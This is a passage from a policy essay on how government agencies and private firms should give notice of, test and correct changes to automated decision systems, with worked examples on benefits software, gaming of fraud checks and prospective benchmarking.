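In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that federal rulemaking had become rigid. Courts, Congress and the White House had each added requirements, so agencies spent years preparing each rule to withstand every possible challenge, or made policy in less open ways. There is good evidence of long delays. Auditors at GAO found in 2012 that significant workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. Research that Citron cites also found that the federal car safety agency wrote fewer rules because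 it feared that courts would overturn them.

Yackee and Yackee tested the claim more broadly in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using federal rules from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued many rules, often quickly, and that procedural requirements generally did not stop them from acting in good time. Their later study of the Interior Department found only weak and mixed evidence of rigidity. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the problem lies in the small number of important, contested rules, which are hard to see in a count of all rules. Such counts also miss rules that an agency never tried to write.

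Pierce's distinction seems right, and it makes the objection less worrying for most software changes. A plan for routine retraining would probably go through quickly. The move from 60 to 61 might not, because people with organised support would lose care, but it is also the change most worth arguing about.

Delay does the most damage when an update would correct mistakes. If the current version wrongly refuses 200 people a month, a two-month comment period means 400 more wrong refusals. The agency should at least check refusals by hand while it waits. If it can't, it should make the correction first and take comments later.

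Engstrom and Ho point out that an agency may take comments on one model and deploy another. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, trains a model on investment advisers whom staff have referred for enforcement, and each new referral can alter the next version. A shorter comment period would not solve this problem, but asking people to comment on limits for future changes, as in the FDA's device plans, avoids much of it.

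### Gaming

Suppose a benefits office notices that people who invent a rent tend to choose a round number. Its software flags 1,000 claims with rents such as $800, and 200 prove fraudulent. The office publishes the rule, and 150 of the 200 fraudsters write $803 next time. The software now flags 850 claims, 50 of them fraudulent and 800 from honest tenants. The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent has fallen from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

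Disclosing a check does much less damage when people can pass it only by doing what the agency wants. If the agency announces that it will compare reported wages with employers' records, the easiest response is to report wages correctly.

Engstrom and Ho therefore distinguish enforcement, where publishing an algorithm may do more harm than good, from decisions about benefits, where claimants have good reason to know the criteria. Secrecy is only a partial defence against gaming, though. In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to see to a photograph of a panda, and an image model classified it as a gibbon. A wealthy firm might similarly learn to word its disclosures so that a regulator's model rates them as low risk.

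Outsiders can learn about a secret rule's effects without seeing the rule. The US tax agency does not publish the formula that scores tax returns for audit, but in 2023 a research team that included Ho used audit records to estimate that the agency audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. That estimate reveals a serious problem without helping anyone evade an audit. An office can publish similar figures itself, announce that a new check is coming, and let an independent inspector see the formula.

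Officials can overuse the objection that publishing a rule helps fraudsters. Michigan's method of spreading wages evenly over a quarter was an arithmetic mistake, and publishing it would have helped far more honest claimants than fraudsters.

### Notices nobody reads and models nobody can explain

Few people read government notices. Strandburg cites a study in which eight rules from two federal agencies drew no comments from individual citizens. In another study, individuals sent most of the comments on three regulations, but almost all of the individuals' comments on two of them were form letters.

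A notice can still work if the right person reads it, such as a legal aid lawyer or someone at a disability charity. Strandburg therefore asks whether an advocacy group with relevant expertise and moderate resources could understand the notice. Similarly, Bloch-Wehba (2020) notes in *Access to Algorithms* that anyone can use public records laws, including a journalist unaffected by the system, so the work of exposing it need not fall on people who have just lost their benefits.

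Such readers need something they can understand. Citron recommends publishing the source code, which would help with systems that follow written rules. But the Arkansas plaintiffs' lawyer received the care formula as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinise, according to Engstrom and Ho. Even the engineers may be unable to explain a machine-learning model's result. Judges face the same difficulty, and *Machine Rulemaking* (2025) examines how they should review rules that agencies develop with such models.

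Strandburg replies that most of the important choices around a model are perfectly explainable, and proposes a notice in two parts. The first would describe the rule. For the home care model that selects people for eligibility checks, it might contain:

- **what software decides and what people decide:** the model chooses whom to check, and staff judge the papers
- **what the model is supposed to assess:** whether someone may no longer qualify
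- **what it actually predicts:** whether the department closed similar files after past checks
- **which facts it uses:** for example, age, recent hospital stays and the date of the last nurse's visit
- **what staff must do with the result:** ask everyone it flags for medical and financial papers

A carers' group could find a serious flaw here without seeing the model's weights. The department closed some past files because people missed the deadline, so the model may have learned to find people who struggle with paperwork.

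The second part would be a record of where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests. Strandburg would keep the data itself private, but would not let agencies sign contracts that keep this record secret.

This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. People can read an ordinary rule and imagine how it would treat an unusual case, which they cannot do with an inscrutable model. Approximate explanations sometimes help. In one experiment, a model seemed able to tell wolves from dogs, but nearly all the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. When people saw an approximate explanation of its predictions, almost all of them realised that snow played a key part. Strandburg doubts that these methods will work as well for rare cases. An agency should admit that uncertainty in the notice, and for some decisions the uncertainty may be a reason not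 to use the model.

### Avoidance

A strict notice duty could give agencies a reason to avoid it. If notice had to explain how a system would treat every imaginable case, no agency using an inscrutable model could comply. Strandburg fears that agencies and courts would then decide that fewer systems count as rules. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an agency has a lot to gain by classifying an algorithm as guidance, which it can change easily and need not publish.

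Agencies could also avoid the duty by dropping the software and letting staff decide case by case. That can be an improvement, but human discretion can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same court. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees reducing such inconsistency as one of the main benefits AI could offer agencies, although its opacity threatens other values of administrative law. A duty that drove agencies away from software could leave people with decisions harder to predict and audit.

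The best safeguard is to apply the duty to policy changes in any form. An agency then could not avoid giving notice by moving a cut-off from code into an email to staff. But the duty could not make an agency announce the private habits of individual caseworkers, so some incentive to rely on unrecorded judgement would remain.

Exempting every tool that only advises staff would leave another gap, because staff are not always free to ignore the advice. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, US officials used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. They presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing.

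More broadly, Haim doubts that outside legal duties change agencies much. Repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to fix the US disability benefits system, while internal quality programmes have often done better. That is a good reason to invest in internal checks, but a private manual cannot give a family time to arrange other care before a policy changes. Haim also lists resistance and misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal governance.

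### Deciding a random sample by hand

Engstrom and Ho think requiring notice and comment for every tool would be a mistake, partly because a slow procedure could discourage agencies from adopting useful tools when government already lags behind the private sector. They see a better case for comment when a tool shifts benefits between groups. For example, a fast track for disability claims might leave behind people who apply on paper, and the public could discuss whether the staff time it saves should go to helping them.

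Their main proposal is **prospective benchmarking**. An agency that adopts a tool would have staff decide a random sample of new cases without it, then compare the results with those from cases where the tool was used.

Suppose the home care department starts using software to decide 20,000 new applications a year. The department picks 1,000 at random for experienced nurses to decide without seeing the software's answers, and runs the software on the same files in the background.

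| | Software approves | Software refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses approve | 550 | 70 | 620 |
| Nurses refuse | 50 | 330 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The nurses and the software disagree about 120 of the 1,000 applicants, although their approval rates are similar, at 62 and 60 per cent. Of the 70 people whom only the nurses would approve, 40 have dementia, compared with 150 of all 1,000 applicants. If the pattern holds for the other 19,000 applications, the software is refusing about 760 people with dementia a year whom nurses would accept. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true number is probably between 530 and 990.

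The nurses may sometimes be wrong, so a second team should review the 120 files without knowing which answer came from the software. If each original decision takes two hours, the 1,000 cases need little more than one full-time nurse.

This check can find errors nobody knew about, including many like those Colorado's programmers made. It would probably have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, because doctors deciding without the model would have treated patients with asthma as high risk. It also works on a vendor's secret software, since the agency needs only the results.

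But benchmarking would miss the move from 60 to 61, because nurses would refuse the same people as the software if the department had told them to apply a cut-off of 61. The comparison cannot show that the standard is unfair, or that cutting everyone's hours by 3 per cent would be better. It can also miss rare problems. If a condition affects one applicant in 2,000, there is about a 60 per cent chance that nobody in the sample has it, whereas a patients' group could explain the problem in a single letter. The results also arrive only after the software has decided many real cases.

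Engstrom and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses of benchmarking. Reviewers who have worked with a tool may come to look only for the errors it flags, so the team should include people with long experience of the work before the tool was introduced. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to beat the tool, while those who support it may copy what they expect it to do. Using teams makes such distortion harder. Agencies also have little incentive to look for their own failures, so Congress or the president might have to require benchmarking.

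### Coglianese's more favourable view

The law professor Cary Coglianese is much more optimistic about automated government. Bloch-Wehba cites his work with David Lehr for the view that government algorithms can generally meet legal requirements for transparency, but will not always do so.

Coglianese compares AI to a thermometer. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could explain what an AI system is for and how it works in general terms, then show that it performs at least as well as the old process. He also argues that automation can reduce corruption and stop staff from departing from policy. And because an AI system needs a precisely defined goal, using one could lead legislatures and agencies to be clearer about what they want. His main worry is that automated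 systems lack empathy, so he wants people to keep the chance to speak to a human.

The comparison works for systems that measure a fact someone can check, but less well for "substantial need". A thermometer measures how warm the food is, but a person has to decide how warm is too warm, just as a person has to decide the home care cut-off. Coglianese's point about precise goals also supports the case for notice, because an agency that has had to define its goal exactly has something clear to publish.

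*The Automated Administrative State* is more pessimistic, arguing that when agencies automate, they can abandon the expertise and nimbleness that justify having them at all. It concludes that agencies should adopt tools that strengthen those qualities, not that they should reject the technology. A slow notice procedure can also make an agency less nimble, which is another reason to reserve the procedure for changes that matter.

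### What private firms owe

Strandburg accepts that the democratic argument for giving reasons is weaker for private firms, because customers don't have the same right to set a bank's goals as citizens have to set an agency's. Firms also face some pressure from customers, who can demand explanations or leave, and from laws against fraud and discrimination.

The other arguments for notice apply to firms much as they do to agencies. Firms' software can change policy, outsiders may know things its designers don't, and people need time to adapt. A firm may therefore often owe people a warning without owing them an answer to every objection. Suppose a lender decides to count unpaid phone bills against applicants. Two months' notice would give people time to pay the bills without requiring the lender to defend its choice to each of them.

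As with platforms, much depends on how easily people can leave. A job applicant whom an employer's software rejects is not a customer who can switch to a competitor. A contractor that runs a benefits system should not get the lighter treatment, because the state is still using its power over the claimant.

### Substitutes for advance notice

Organisations have several other ways to limit the harm from a change, and can combine them.

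| Substitute | Main benefit | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Outsiders can match a shift in results to a date | Few people will see it | Every change that could alter results |
| Staged rollout | A fault affects few people at first | Similar people get different treatment for a while | New tools and retrained models |
| Expiry date | The agency has to justify keeping the change | Officials may keep renewing it | Pilots and emergency measures |
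| Comment after the change | People can discuss actual results | Officials may already be committed | Changes that cannot wait |
| Quick reversal | Harm stops soon after someone finds it | Some losses are permanent | Faulty updates |

A staged rollout can reveal a fault before it harms many people. If an update wrongly closes one file in a hundred, releasing it to all 50,000 home care recipients would cut off 500 people. Releasing it to a random 2,500 first would cut off about 25, and staff could phone everyone whose file had closed before extending the release. Staged rollouts suit technical changes better than deliberate cuts, since the department already knows that a cut will take care away.

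Comment after a change is useful only if the agency has to respond. In 2012, GAO reported on a sample that included 123 major rules that federal agencies had issued without a proposal. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules but had not responded to the comments on 26 of the 77. An expiry date can help by making the change lapse unless the agency publishes its responses.

Quick reversal protects people who receive payments better than people who receive services. An agency can repay a missed benefit with interest, but it cannot later provide the help someone needed to get out of bed on a particular day. To reverse a change, the agency also needs a working copy of the old system and a record of everyone whose result changed.

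An urgent fix should usually start with reversing the faulty update. Suppose the department discovers on a Friday that Thursday's update wrongly closed 300 files. It should restore Wednesday's version immediately, phone the 300 people and record the fault in the public log that day.

If an automated system has a security hole, the department using it may have to install a new version at once. It could log the change the same day, set the new version to expire after 90 days and take comments for the first 45. To keep the new version longer, the department would have to answer the objections and publish figures on how people's results had changed.
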